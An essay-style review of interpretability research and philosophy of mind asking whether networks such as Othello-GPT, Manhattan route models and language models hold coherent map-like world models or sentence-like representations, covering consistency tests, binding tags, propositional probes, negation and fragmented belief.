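A sequence of moves or directions leads to a state, such as a board position or a street corner. What can legally come next depends only on the state, not on how the sequence reached it. Let q(s) be the state that sequence s leads to, L(q) the set of continuations that are legal from state q, and M(s) the set of continuations that the network allows after s. The network tracks the states coherently and correctly if, for every legal sequence s,

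M(s) = L(q(s))

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) derived two tests from this condition. The compression test checks whether the network allows the same continuations after two sequences that lead to the same state. The distinction test checks whether the network allows different continuations, where it should, after two sequences that lead to different states. The network counts as allowing a continuation if it gives each step a probability above a threshold, usually 1 percent.

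Suppose a street has four junctions, numbered 1 to 4 from west to east, and every trip starts at junction 1. E means a move one junction east, and W means a move one junction west.

| Directions so far | Junction reached | Is EE legal next? | Is WW legal next? |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 2 | yes | no |
| EEW | 2 | yes | no |
| EE | 3 | no | yes |

The first two rows give a compression test. Both trips end at junction 2, so a network that allows WW after EEW but not after E fails it. The first and third rows give a distinction test. A network that always allows both directions fails this test, although it passes the compression test.

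Checking only the next step would reveal neither mistake, since E and W are both legal in all three rows. Vafa and colleagues give an extreme example, a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. A program that chose columns at random, without tracking the board, would still make a legal move in more than 99 percent of positions.

Both tests compare the network with the true map, so a network with a coherent but mistaken map can fail. If it represented our street as having a fifth junction, it would allow EE from both junction 2 and junction 3. It would then fail to distinguish the two junctions, even though all its answers would fit a single map.

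### Taxi routes through Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues trained three networks on turn-by-turn directions between points in Manhattan, which they represented as 4,580 junctions and 9,846 streets. The first network learned from the shortest routes between the start and end points of real taxi rides. The second learned from the shortest routes after street lengths were randomly changed to imitate traffic, and the third learned from random walks.

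| Training routes | Next turn is legal | Probe finds the junction | Compression | Distinction (recall) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Shortest, with traffic | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Recall is the share of distinguishing continuations that the network allows from the first state but not from the second. The probe scores show that a network can encode its location and still treat two routes to the same place differently.

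The compression test is strict because the researchers sampled 30 complete continuations for each pair of routes and gave the pair a score of zero for a single disagreement. The results also depend on the threshold. When they lowered it from 1 percent to 0.01 percent, the random-walk network's compression score rose to 0.79 and its distinction recall was still 0.97. At one in a million, compression rose to 0.99 but recall fell to 0.11. So the random-walk network is more coherent than its score of 0.50 suggests, though no threshold they tried gave it a near-perfect score on both tests.

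Balogh and Jelasity object to this reliance on a threshold. In their chess experiments, an adversary plays only legal moves and tries to make the network's top choice illegal. Their most effective adversary succeeded in 97 percent of games against a network trained on ten million random games, compared with 17 percent for an opponent that played the legal moves the network rated most likely. All 24 of their networks made such errors. This method proves that errors exist, but one illegal move does not show whether the network has an inconsistent board or a consistent one with a mistake in it.

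Vafa and colleagues came closer to answering that question when they tried to draw the map implied by a network's routes. They started with the real junctions and 6,400 routes from the random-walk network. Whenever a route was impossible on the real streets, their program added a street so that it could continue. The resulting map had streets labelled north-west that led east, and many that would have to cross over others. As a control, they inserted random errors into correct routes at the network's own error rate. The map drawn from these routes was much closer to the real one, so the network's errors do not look like occasional random errors by a system with a good map.

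But the program added streets one at a time, so it may have missed a better map. A street labelled north-west that leads east is impossible on a scale map but possible in a graph, so the reconstruction is better evidence against a scale map than against a graph.

The researchers also introduced detours by replacing some of a network's turns with other legal ones. Without detours, 99 percent of the first network's routes were valid. That fell to 69 percent when they replaced 1 percent of turns at random, and to 8 percent when they replaced 10 percent. The random-walk network still produced valid routes 97 percent of the time when they replaced half the turns, so it could usually recover from a detour despite the flaws in its map.

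### Two Othello networks, two results

Vafa and colleagues applied the same tests to the two Othello networks from Li and colleagues. The network trained on championship games scored 0.00 for compression and 0.27 for distinction recall, while the one trained on random games scored 0.98 and 1.00. With random detours, at least 97 percent of the random-game network's games remained legal at every rate tested. The championship network's share of legal games fell to 66 percent when 1 percent of moves were replaced, and to 5 percent when 10 percent were replaced.

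The threshold may explain part of the championship network's failure. A network that predicts expert play should give a terrible legal move a very low probability, and the test counts a probability below the threshold as a rejection of the move. The detours are stronger evidence against the network because they depend on whether the moves it selects are legal.

Millière and Buckner ask whether a world model should be "globally coherent", meaning that it respects the constraints and equivalences of the whole domain. They cite Vafa and colleagues as part of their evidence that the Othello network falls short of this. Vafa and colleagues' results support that claim for the network trained on championship games, but the network trained on random games passed their tests. Most of the research on the board state, including all the editing experiments with "mine" and "theirs", concerns the random-game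 network.

The network passed a limited test, though. To build it, the researchers simulated 1,000 random games and looked for positions that occurred in more than one. Random games soon diverge, so most of these positions must come from the first few moves. The test is therefore little evidence of whether the network would recognise a position that two games reached by very different routes after 30 moves.

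Vafa and colleagues also gave language models seating puzzles, in which a state is the set of arrangements that fit the clues. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues fixed the arrangement, but its compression score was only 0.21. These models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores don't show what current models can do. But unlike Othello, the puzzles can test whether a system stays coherent when its information is incomplete.

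*What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, a later paper by three of the same researchers and a new colleague, examines what a network carries over from one task to another. The researchers assigned each Othello board a 0 or a 1 at random, trained networks on a few examples, and tested them on other games. A network that relied on the board should give the same answer for any two games that reach the same position. The transformer scored 0.70 out of 1 on this measure, about the same as an untrained network. It scored 0.62 for giving different answers to different boards, compared with 0.84 for the untrained network.

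The networks were more likely to give the same answer for two different boards if the boards had the same legal moves. Networks trained to output the whole board often produced one that contained errors but had the right legal moves. The researchers conclude that a network often recovers only "enough of" the board to determine the legal next moves. They found a similar pattern in a network that predicted the orbits of planets almost perfectly. After further training to predict forces, its predictions fitted a different law of gravity for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's.

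These experiments show which features of a game a network relies on when it learns something new. Probes can still recover the complete board from the network's activations, so the results do not show that it is missing. The activations also contain information about recent moves and legal replies, and further training on a few examples may not be enough to make the network rely on the board instead.

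### Local rules and a whole board

In *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024) investigated how the random-game network computes the board. They found a neuron that follows a rule about a single line of squares. If the latest move is A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4, the neuron treats B4, C4 and D4 as "theirs". A disc on A4 often does capture along that line, but the rule also applies when it shouldn't. In those cases, the network reaches the right answer only in later layers.

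They found many neurons that respond to particular patterns of discs. Othello has 1,036 patterns along a line that make a move legal, and neurons in three of the layers detected three-quarters of them almost perfectly. Their best guess was that the network uses only a large collection of independent rules of thumb, though they could not rule out that it also uses one compact procedure.

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* automated the search for such rules. A program predicted each neuron's activity with a decision tree, a branching series of up to four yes-or-no questions about the position and the latest move. When the researchers replaced the neurons that the trees described well with the trees' outputs, the network still predicted legal moves accurately. Removing those neurons instead sharply reduced its accuracy. The rules therefore capture much of what these neurons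 contribute. But the study also cites evidence of circuits that carry changes of ownership from one move to the next, which its trees would not capture.

A system can use local rules to produce a unified board. Suppose ten surveyors each measure one district of a town by rough methods, and an office corrects their mistakes and prints the result. The town then has one map, although no single method produced it. Similarly, a network's board is coherent if its parts fit together and it guides the network consistently, even if the network computes it with local rules.

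Readers of the post by Lin and colleagues pointed out that it would be hard for a transformer to work in any other way. Even a short program that checks for legal moves runs a long series of local checks. If it ran them all at once, they would look like a mass of unrelated rules. The network cannot update a finished board move by move, so it has to combine partial results, some of which will be wrong.

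In *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, Mitchell objects that a bag of heuristics is not abstract and would not help on a ten-by-ten board, for example. This is a good reason to doubt that the network understands Othello as people do, but it doesn't show that the network lacks a map, since a street plan of one town is still a map even though it doesn't help in another.

Probes are poorly suited to detecting an incoherent representation of the board. A probe assigns each square one of three states, so even if the network held conflicting records of D4, the probe's output would show only one. The tests based on continuations avoid this problem because they depend on the network's predictions.

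Illegal moves offer another way to look for conflict, because the current board rules them out. *From States to Dynamics* examined three kinds: playing on an occupied square, playing on an empty square without capturing anything, and making a move legal only for the other player. Linear probes accurately separated legal from illegal moves and also distinguished the three kinds.

The researchers then tried a detector that needs no labelled examples of illegal moves. It measures how far the activation shifts from one move to the next. These shifts tend to be smaller after an illegal move. Given one illegal and one legal move, the detector gave the illegal one the higher score about 68 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. The rate rose to 75 percent when the researchers first used another network to break the activations into simpler features. The detector did better on moves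 that captured nothing (76 percent) than on moves to occupied squares (60 percent), even though the list of moves usually shows directly that a square is occupied.

This suggests that the network's states contain information about whether a move fits the game. But the researchers did not experiment with changing those states, so they do not claim that the network uses this information. They also found that the total probability the network gives to illegal moves rises during a game and reaches 7.1 percent at move 58. If the network holds a coherent board, its predictions follow that board less closely towards the end of the game.

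### One network with two sets of rules

In all these Othello experiments, a given list of moves leads to only one correct board. *MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) removed this restriction by training each network on games from two versions of Othello, without labelling which version each game followed.

In one variant, NoMidFlip, a move flips only the two discs at the ends of a captured line. Suppose White has discs on C4, D4 and E4, Black has one on B4, and Black plays F4. In ordinary Othello all three white discs turn black, but in NoMidFlip the disc on D4 stays white. The same moves therefore lead to two different boards, and the network often cannot yet distinguish the two games.

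The network represented the boards of both games in mostly the same way. The probe directions for the two games were very similar, and editing a NoMidFlip board with the directions from ordinary Othello worked nearly as well as using the NoMidFlip directions. The directions for a square differed more if its state was more likely to differ between the games. Even when the moves so far were legal in both games, probes could recover information about both boards, though as the game went on they became less accurate about the NoMidFlip state of squares that differed between the boards.

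Chawla and colleagues also found a small circuit in the middle layers that signals which game is more likely. They altered this signal before any move had revealed which game was being played, and measured the probability the network gave to moves legal in only one of the two games. Moves legal only in ordinary Othello received 48 percent of that probability before the change. Pushing the signal one way raised their share to 68 percent, and pushing it the other way lowered it to 1 percent.

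We could describe this as two maps, or as one map with alternative entries for a few squares. Either way, the signal controls which of two incompatible boards guides the next move, which a single map cannot do alone. The case resembles that of the robot that assigns probabilities to two maps of the same corridor.

The other variant, DelFlank, removes captured discs from the board, and a move only has to touch one of the player's own discs. Of 20 million random DelFlank games, only about 19 would still fit the rules of both games at move ten. When a sequence did fit both, the network treated it as ordinary Othello early on. Probes in the fifth layer were about 99 percent accurate for the ordinary board and only 67 percent accurate for the DelFlank board. A single change, pushing the second layer towards DelFlank, partly restored the DelFlank board, raising probe accuracy for it to 77 percent.

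The study covers only one network architecture and only pairs of games mixed in equal proportions, but it shows that the number of board representations a network keeps can depend on whether its training made a second one useful.

### Several maps in one mind

A defender of the map theory can reply that people do not have a single coherent map either. David Lewis wrote in *Logic for Equivocators* (1982) that he had believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel.

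Egan (2021), in *Fragmented Models of Belief*, describes how someone with these beliefs might behave. When asked which way is north, he points at right angles to the street if he is on Nassau Street, and along the tracks if he is on the train. In both places, he says that the street and the railway are parallel. No single map would explain all of this, but two would. On the street he uses a map with both lines running east to west, and on the train he uses one with both running north to south. Each map is coherent, and he runs into problems only if he has to use them together.

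Egan calls such belief fragmented and says people "don't always steer by the same map". He also describes cases without any inconsistency. In one, Lucille cannot answer when asked to name the youngest von Trapp child in *The Sound of Music*, but when asked whether it was Gretl, she says "Yes, of course." She uses the information to answer the second question but not the first.

If a network can have several maps, failing a compression test no longer refutes the map theory. But if the theory's defenders can add another map after every failure, no result could refute it, because any behaviour would fit a theory that allows one map for each sequence of directions.

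Norby, in *Against fragmentation*, makes a similar complaint about fragmentation theories of human belief. A fragmentation theorist can say that people act on a belief whenever the fragment containing it is active. But if "active" just means that the fragment is guiding action, the claim is only that people act on a belief when they act on it. To make real predictions, the theorist has to specify in advance when each fragment will be active. *Fragmentation and logical omniscience* partly does this by tying each fragment to a particular choice condition.

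Norby thinks that once psychologists have found these conditions, we will no longer need fragments to explain what people do. We could instead list which cue retrieves which memory, since each memory has its own cues. A picture of an octopus, for example, may remind someone of what they know about octopuses but not of what they know about spiders, even if the same memory system stores both.

This objection is strong if every belief has its own cue, but weaker if many beliefs switch on and off together. When Lewis boards the train, the directions of the street, the railway and everything he locates by them should all change at once. A theory of several maps predicts that beliefs will change together in this way, whereas separately stored sentences could each change independently. Researchers can test the theory by finding a condition that selects a map, then checking that many relations change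 with it and stay consistent with one another.

In networks, unlike in people, researchers can look for this condition directly and alter it. *MetaOthello* is a partial example, because Chawla and colleagues found a signal for which game is being played and changed it before the moves had revealed the game. The DelFlank result is closest to what the theory predicts, since one change improved the accuracy of a whole board, though not to the level of the ordinary board. Sentences could also switch in groups if they were filed together, so success here would be clearer evidence for fragments than for maps.

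Nobody has found a comparable condition for the Manhattan networks. The compression test compares routes with the same current junction and destination, so neither of these can determine which map is in use. The direction of arrival might, just as Lewis's map depended on whether he was walking or on the train. Vafa and colleagues found that the shortest-route network had lower compression scores at junctions with more two-way streets, which a traveller can reach from more directions. But these junctions also have more ways out, so there are more continuations for the network to get wrong. Comparing only routes that arrive from the same direction would help separate these explanations. If the network treated those routes alike, it might have a few coherent maps. Otherwise, anyone defending the claim that it steers by maps would need yet another condition, and the claim would be harder to take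 seriously.

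## Sentence-like structure in language models

A network without one coherent map might instead store separate statements, like a list of sentences. Language models are a good place to look for such statements because the text they are trained on is full of "not", "if" and "every", and much of it is about things with no spatial layout.

At a minimum, sentence-like structure requires a model to keep statements apart. After the text "Greg lives in Italy. Carol lives in France", a model that stored only the set {Greg, Carol, Italy, France} would have no record of where Carol lives. This is the binding problem that Fodor and Pylyshyn raised. The pairing exists only in this text, so the model has to record it in its activations.

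### Tags that keep pairs apart

In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (2023), Feng and Steinhardt propose that models solve the problem with matching tags, which they call binding IDs. Their main test used pairs of sentences like "Greg lives in the capital city of Italy", followed by a question about which city each person lives in. On their account, the model works in four steps:

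1. It assigns a tag to each pair, whatever the words are. Greg and Italy get the first tag, and Carol and France get the second.
2. At each name, it adds the tag to the vector for that name.
3. At each country, it adds the matching tag to the vector for that country.
4. When a question mentions Greg, it retrieves the country whose tag matches his.

For pair number k, with name e and country a, the two activations are

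Z_name = f(e) + b(k)

Z_country = g(a) + c(k)

where f and g give the vectors for the words, and b and c give the tags.

If this is right, the parts should be interchangeable. While the model processed one text, Feng and Steinhardt replaced its activation for the first country with the corresponding activation from another text. The model then answered as though Greg lived in the new country, while its answer about Carol stayed the same. They also swapped the signals that mark the positions of the two names. The answers hardly changed, so the model was not just pairing each name with the nearest country.

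The most direct test changes only the tags. Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between the second tag and the first by averaging over 500 texts with different words but the same tags. Adding this difference to the representation of the first person's name and subtracting it from that of the second person's name should make the model swap the two people's countries.

| Tags swapped | Answers about the first person that match the text | Answers about the second person that match the text |
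|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Countries' tags | 0% | 3% |
| Names' tags | 0% | 1% |
| Both | 97% | 99% |

Random vectors of the same size had almost no effect. Tags also carried over between tasks. Tags taken from descriptions of coloured shapes gave 71 percent accuracy on texts with three pairs, compared with 88 percent for the texts' own tags and 33 percent for guessing. Feng and Steinhardt found this mechanism in every sufficiently large model they tested from two families, but the models used a different method for one question-answering task.

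These results are good evidence of discrete constituents, one of the six properties of a language of thought. Researchers can replace the model's representation of Italy without changing its representation of Greg, and each has its own activation, unlike the squares of the Othello board. However, some of this separateness comes from the input, which already consists of separate words.

The edits also changed which city the model named. To answer "Rome", the model had to combine the country in the text with what it had learned about capitals. This is a small sign of inferential promiscuity, since the model could use the pairing in at least one further step of inference.

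The evidence for role-filler independence is less complete. A shared tag shows that Greg and Italy belong together, but since people live in countries and not the reverse, the model doesn't have to record which one fills which role. If "John" and "Mary" shared a tag, the tag alone would not show who loves whom. The model could mark the roles with its separate tags for names and countries, but testing this would require the same words to appear in both roles.

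### What the tags record

The tags seem to depend largely on order of mention. *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) found a part of the activations that mainly encodes this order and reported that it causally affects which attribute a model binds to which entity.

*Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) showed that using order to find a pair works well for two or three pairs but poorly in long lists. In one of the paper's lists, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea. In a second list, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Ann loves. The researchers copied the activation at the end of this question, just before the model retrieves the answer, into a run on the first list. The model's new answer depends on what the activation specifies.

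| What the activation specifies | Answer from the first list |
|---|---|
| The second pair | jam |
| Whatever goes with Ann | ale |
| The word "pie" itself | pie |

In lists of 20 groups, position almost entirely determined the answer near the beginning and end, but it accounted for only about 20 percent of answers in the middle. The other two mechanisms had more influence there, and answers that none of the three predicted tended to come from nearby groups. A formula combining all three matched one model's probabilities with a similarity of 0.95 out of 1. Position alone scored 0.44, worse than treating every group as equally likely. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found the same mixture in nine models with between 2 and 72 billion parameters. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) also separates order from word identity and tests both with interventions.

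Looking up the item paired with Ann is close to what a symbol system would do. Using a position signal that blurs into neighbouring pairs is less like a symbol system, because there is no obvious reason why a store of sentences would confuse the ninth with the tenth more often than with the second. But people also remember the beginning and end of a list best, so the blurring does not distinguish models from human thinkers.

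### Reading out whole statements

Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, used these tags to build a probe that outputs a list of statements such as LivesIn(Greg, Italy). Each test passage gives the country, favourite food and occupation of two people, which makes six statements. Linear probes first detect the names, countries, foods and occupations. The full probe then matches each country, food and occupation to one of the names by measuring how similar their tags are.

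To find the part of the activation that holds the tags, Feng and colleagues erased the difference between two pairs, so the model could only guess. They then looked for small changes to the activations for a name and a country that together restored the right answer. Changing 50 of the activation's 5,120 dimensions was enough to swap the pairs.

The probe was trained on simple English templates and tested on short stories and Spanish translations of those stories. The model was Tulu-2, a version of Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters. The table compares the probe with the model's own answers to questions about each passage. Overlap is the number of statements on both the output list and the correct list, divided by the number on at least one of them.

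| Passages | Probe: all six right | Probe: overlap | Answers: all six right | Answers: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templates | 97% | 0.99 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Stories | 55% | 0.90 | 93% | 0.98 |
| Spanish stories | 26% | 0.78 | 40% | 0.78 |
| Templates, with an instruction to answer the opposite | 98% | 0.99 | 7% | 0.49 |
| Spanish stories, after training to answer wrongly | 9% | 0.68 | 0% | 0.00 |

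A probe that found all the right words but got half the pairings wrong would have an overlap of 3/9, or 0.33. Feng and colleagues got this overlap when they replaced their measure of tag similarity with a random one, so the probe needs the tags to succeed.

Although the probe was trained only on English, it identified both occupations in 74 percent of the Spanish passages and both foods in 58 percent. The states it detects are therefore not tied to particular English words, which is relevant to whether they have abstract conceptual content.

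The probe does not test for the predicate "lives in", although the notation LivesIn(Greg, Italy) suggests predicate-argument structure. Every country in the passages is one where someone lives, so the probe detects Italy and the researchers' scheme supplies the predicate. Given "Greg lives in Italy but was born in Peru", the probe would output both LivesIn(Greg, Italy) and LivesIn(Greg, Peru). Feng and colleagues list role-filler binding among the features future probes should cover.

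Order of mention also affects the probe. In one test, the passage introduced two friends and then gave the country of "the latter" before that of "the former". The probe got both countries right 44 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing each one separately and zero for relying only on order. The tags therefore seem to reflect both the meaning of the text and its word order.

Feng and colleagues conclude that a model can represent a passage faithfully and still answer unfaithfully. This is not very surprising when the prompt asks for the opposite answer, since a model may need the right answer in order to avoid it. The result after training on wrong answers is more informative, because the probe still recovered most of the statements although the model gave none of them. In a third test, passages stated the genders of people in stereotypically male or female jobs. The probe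 was less biased than the model's answers but still did worse when the passage contradicted the stereotype, so some of the bias seems to affect the binding itself. These tests do not settle whether a faithful representation amounts to a belief.

### Following a chain of assignments

In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) studied a task in which the same symbol can have different roles. They trained a small transformer from scratch on 450,000 short programs. A program might contain the lines k = 2, j = k and w = j, along with irrelevant lines, and the model had to give the value of w. Finding the answer meant tracing back through one to four assignments.

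The network learned in three phases. It first guessed digits and was right about 12 percent of the time. It then relied on numbers in the first two lines, which raised accuracy to 56 percent because long chains often start there. Finally it learned to follow the chain and got more than 99.9 percent of new programs right.

To trace how it did this, Wu and colleagues ran the network on a copy of each program with a different starting number, then copied activations from that run into the original run. If an activation carries the value, copying it should change the answer to the new number. When the answer was not on the first line, the value generally moved along the chain, from the 2 to the k in j = k, then to the j in w = j. One attention head took part in both the second and third steps, so the network seems to reuse an operation on its own results, as in "John's daughter's daughter". In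 the longest chains, Wu and colleagues lost track of the value partway.

The network also kept numbers and variable names in separate parts of its activations. Swapping the contents of one of these parts changed the answer as predicted in 92 percent of cases for numbers and 87 percent for names.

This is better evidence of role-filler independence than names and countries provide. The variable j receives a value in j = k and supplies one in w = j, and reversing either line would change the program. The order of the lines may help the network somewhat, since a variable on the right must already have a value.

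The network kept its early shortcut, and still tended to send the number on the first line straight to the end when that number was the answer. These programs also suit symbols, as Othello suits maps, so the experiment cannot show that training on ordinary text produces the same mechanism. It does show that a transformer can learn such a mechanism without a built-in operation for binding. Fodor and Pylyshyn could reply that the network only implements a symbol system, but it would still have learned the symbols.

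### When the facts change

Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, tested language models on texts about seven boxes. Each text lists what is in the boxes, describes objects being put in, removed or moved, and asks about one box. The models seem to leave the facts spread over the text and gather the relevant ones when they reach the question, rather than keep a running record of every box. From the activation at the end of the question, probes identified which box an object was in less than 30 percent of the time (chance was about 12 percent). Probes for whether an object was in the box asked about were right nearly 90 percent of the time (chance was 50 percent).

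The models' way of handling removal has a weakness. If the text says to remove the jar from Box 2, the model attaches a tag to the jar that makes the word "jar" less likely in any answer. Because the tag is attached only to the jar, it cannot express that the jar is no longer in Box 2 specifically. Tang and colleagues used this mechanism to predict new kinds of error and then found them in the models' answers.

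*A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (2026) describes how models update pairs after a swap, but each of its texts contains only one swap.

### Negation

Even a model that binds words perfectly could lack a symbol for "not". In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) considered two ways a model might complete "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". It could favour words for animals and suppress those for amphibians, or it could construct a state for "not an amphibian" that favours words such as "mammal".

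Llama 3.1 and Mistral showed evidence of both, with construction contributing more. Attention carries the representation of "not" to the word it negates, and the middle layers pass a combined state to the end of the prompt. In more than 80 percent of examples, the output of these layers favoured words related to the negated phrase as a whole.

The models still often answered negative prompts wrongly. Across six models, the right answer was more probable than the wrong one for only 45 to 58 percent of these prompts, compared with at least 92 percent of positive ones. Yet adding the negation shifted probability toward the right answer at least 95 percent of the time. When Zhou and colleagues switched off attention in the later layers, accuracy on negative prompts rose to between 64 and 69 percent.

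In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked eight models questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and then added "not", so that any city but Madrid would have been acceptable. In 37 to 71 percent of the cases where a model had first answered correctly, it repeated its answer. The rate was about 40 percent for Claude Sonnet 5 and 52 percent for GPT-5.6 Luna, neither of which is among the most capable models now available.

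Repetition was more common when the model was more confident in its original answer. This is hard to reconcile with a logical use of "not", since being sure that the capital is Madrid should make Madrid easier to rule out. In four of the smaller models, Yoon and colleagues found that negation shifted the final activation in much the same direction for different questions. This shift weakened the retrieval of "Madrid" and strengthened another candidate, such as "Paris". Subtracting it brought back the original answer in up to 49 percent of cases in one model.

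A direction that works across many questions behaves as we would expect a reusable symbol to. But a logical "not" reverses the truth conditions of any claim it applies to, and a mechanism that makes one word less likely and another more likely does less than that. The constructed states that Zhou and colleagues describe are closer to logical negation, although a state for "not gas" that favours "solid" is nearer to an opposite than to a negation, because something that is not a gas could also be a liquid.

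Both experiments measure how a single negation changes the model's answer. A stricter test would vary what the "not" covers, as in "Greg does not live in Italy, and Carol lives in France" and "It is not true that Greg lives in Italy and Carol lives in France". If the model applied the same internal representation of "not" to one claim in the first sentence and to the conjunction of both claims in the second, that would be strong evidence of a logical operator. The strong claim about the language of thought also requires counterparts of "every" and "some", which the experiments on binding do not test.

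### Association or inference

In *How LLMs Might Think*, Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026) argue that if language models think at all, they think only by association. In associative thinking, one idea brings up another because the two are linked, as "salt" brings up "pepper", even if the first is not a reason for the second.

Gottlieb and colleagues discuss an account of inference from Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum that sets three conditions. The states must be discursive, which means structured like sentences. A rule built into the thinker must lead from one state to the other because of their structure. Nothing else may be responsible for the step. Gottlieb and colleagues expect that findings about the inner states of language models will mostly support their own view. They also propose a behavioural test, which counts a transition as associative if only non-rational interventions can change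 it.

Wu and colleagues' network may be a counterexample to the idea that transformers can only associate. It goes from w = j and j = 2 to w = 2 whatever the letters are, which looks like following a structural rule. Its shortcut for the first line works differently, largely bypassing the chain of assignments, so a single network can contain both kinds of process.

The evidence from models trained on text is more favourable to Gottlieb and colleagues. Suppressing "Madrid" and promoting "Paris" is easy to describe as association, but binding is harder to classify. Greg and Italy may never have occurred together in the training data, so an association learned in training cannot explain the answer. But a tag could be a temporary association that the model forms as it processes the text. The philosopher Cameron Buckner would draw a less sharp line between association and inference, since he regards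 inference as a refined form of association, based on judging how similar a new case is to earlier ones.

Another sceptical view is that language models represent structure without using structured representations. The swap experiments partly answer this objection, since researchers can exchange parts of the state for "Greg lives in Italy" one at a time. But the experiments leave the objection open for predicates, which the propositional probe presupposes, and for "not" and "every".

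*LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (Loo, Pavlick and Feiman, 2025) provides the best behavioural evidence for sentence-like structure in language models. In its task, the learner sees sets of labelled objects and has to work out what an invented word such as "wudsy" means. It might mean "blue or small but not both", or "the same shape as a yellow object". The first rule requires "or", "and" and "not", and the second also requires something like "some". People had already done the task, and Bayesian programs that started with a set of logical symbols had best predicted their learning.

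Across four experiments, language models fitted the human results at least as well as these programs did. They also made different predictions about which rules people infer, so Loo and colleagues think it unlikely that the models merely implement the same symbolic solution. If so, they escape the dilemma that Fodor and Pylyshyn posed for neural networks. But the result gives only limited support to the language of thought. Loo and colleagues allow that a network's operators might perform only part of the function of "and" and "not", or might depend on what the sentences are about. Behaviour on this task cannot show whether the activations contain separate parts for these operators.

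### Structure in the text and structure in the activations

Much of the text a language model writes has structure that maps lack, including negation, quantifiers and clauses inside clauses. This does not show that the model's activations have the same structure, just as copying out a proof does not show that someone can follow it.

The text can also hold information that a model would otherwise have to track internally. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, the model still had access to the sentences about the boxes when it reached the question, so it didn't need to build a complete internal record. Tang and colleagues also cite findings that written reasoning eases the limit a fixed number of layers places on a transformer. For example, a model working through a long chain of assignments could write "j = 2" and start its next step from that line, with all its layers available again.

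In a version of the language of thought that Piccinini traces to the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, people learn a natural language, internalise it and then think in it. A model that writes out its reasoning uses natural language in a similar way, but the sentences stay outside its activations. If we counted the model and its text as one system, that system would certainly contain sentences, but the hypothesis that Fodor defended was about inner states.

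A sentence in a model's text is also useful only if the model processes it correctly. Yoon and colleagues' models often gave the same answer to a question with and without the word "not". Researchers could add a "not" to one step of a model's written reasoning and check whether its conclusion changes as logic requires. If it did, the model would be using the sentence, though its activations might still represent it in a format that isn't sentence-like.

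## From a map-like state to a belief that something is so

The Othello network's board state has no nesting and no evident symbols for "not" or "every". If a belief has to be sentence-like, the network has no beliefs about the board, however accurate that state is. Those who think that beliefs can be maps reject this condition, and their reasoning has four steps:

1. A map-like state can be correct or incorrect.
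2. Its content divides possible situations into those that fit it and those that do not, as a proposition does.
3. A belief needs a content of this kind and the right role in guiding the believer, but it does not need a sentence-like vehicle.
4. So a map-like state can be a belief that something is so.

The conclusion is only that a map-like state *can* be a belief. To show that the Othello network believes that D5 is black, we would also have to show that its board state plays the right role.

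### When a correspondence represents something

A printed map can be wrong because someone made it to show a particular town. Nobody designed the Othello network's activations to show a board, so something else has to determine when they are correct. Many philosophers appeal to structural correspondence, in which inner states are matched to outer things so that relations among the states mirror relations among the things. For example, in a rat's hippocampus, place cells for adjacent places tend to excite each other strongly, so the connections between the cells mirror which places are next to each other, although the connections are not themselves distances.

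Correspondence alone is not enough for representation, because it is too easy to find. The philosopher Nicholas Shea imagines neurons that differ slightly in colour. Someone might match the neurons to things in the environment so that the differences in colour mirror some relation among those things. The colours would still represent nothing, since no process in the brain responds to them.

Most theorists therefore require exploitation, meaning that the system must use the correspondence to do something. Artiga (2026) defines "structuralism" as the view that structural representations are a distinctive kind because a system exploits a correspondence to accomplish a task. This distinguishes them from detectors, such as smoke alarms, which only respond to the presence of something.

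Iwan Williams, drawing on Shea, divides exploitation into two conditions in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* Causal sensitivity requires later processing to respond to the relations among the inner states. Success relevance requires the system's success at its task to depend on how well those relations match the relations among things in the world. Suppose that distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain happen to mirror the distances between asteroids in another galaxy. Even if the frog's brain responds to the distances between the patterns, the correspondence fails the second condition, because the asteroids don't help explain how the frog catches flies.

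Causal sensitivity concerns relations between states, so it is harder to establish than the influence of a single state. Williams discusses experiments by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, who found that language models name a country's capital partly by adding a particular vector. The vector that turned "Poland" into "Warsaw" could also turn "China" into "Beijing", though it had no effect in 37 percent of cases. Williams suggests that a model might measure the offset between France and Paris in its prompt and then apply it to Poland. If so, the model would be responding to a relation between two states.

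Editing D5 in the Othello network shows that later layers respond to the state for D5, but not that they respond to how that state resembles the state for E5. No experiment has yet established that the network uses the layout of its square vectors, so the board state may be closer to 64 detectors than to a structural representation.

But detectors can also be wrong. When researchers edit D5 to white after the moves E3, D3, C5, the activation misrepresents the game, and the network should start to predict the illegal move B5. The board state can thus be correct or incorrect whether its content comes from structural correspondence or from the information that each square's state carries. In the second case, its correctness conditions are no evidence that it is map-like. *Untangling two questions about mental representation* (2015) similarly separates what gives a state its content from what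 makes it function as a representation, and suggests that some apparently rival theories answer different questions.

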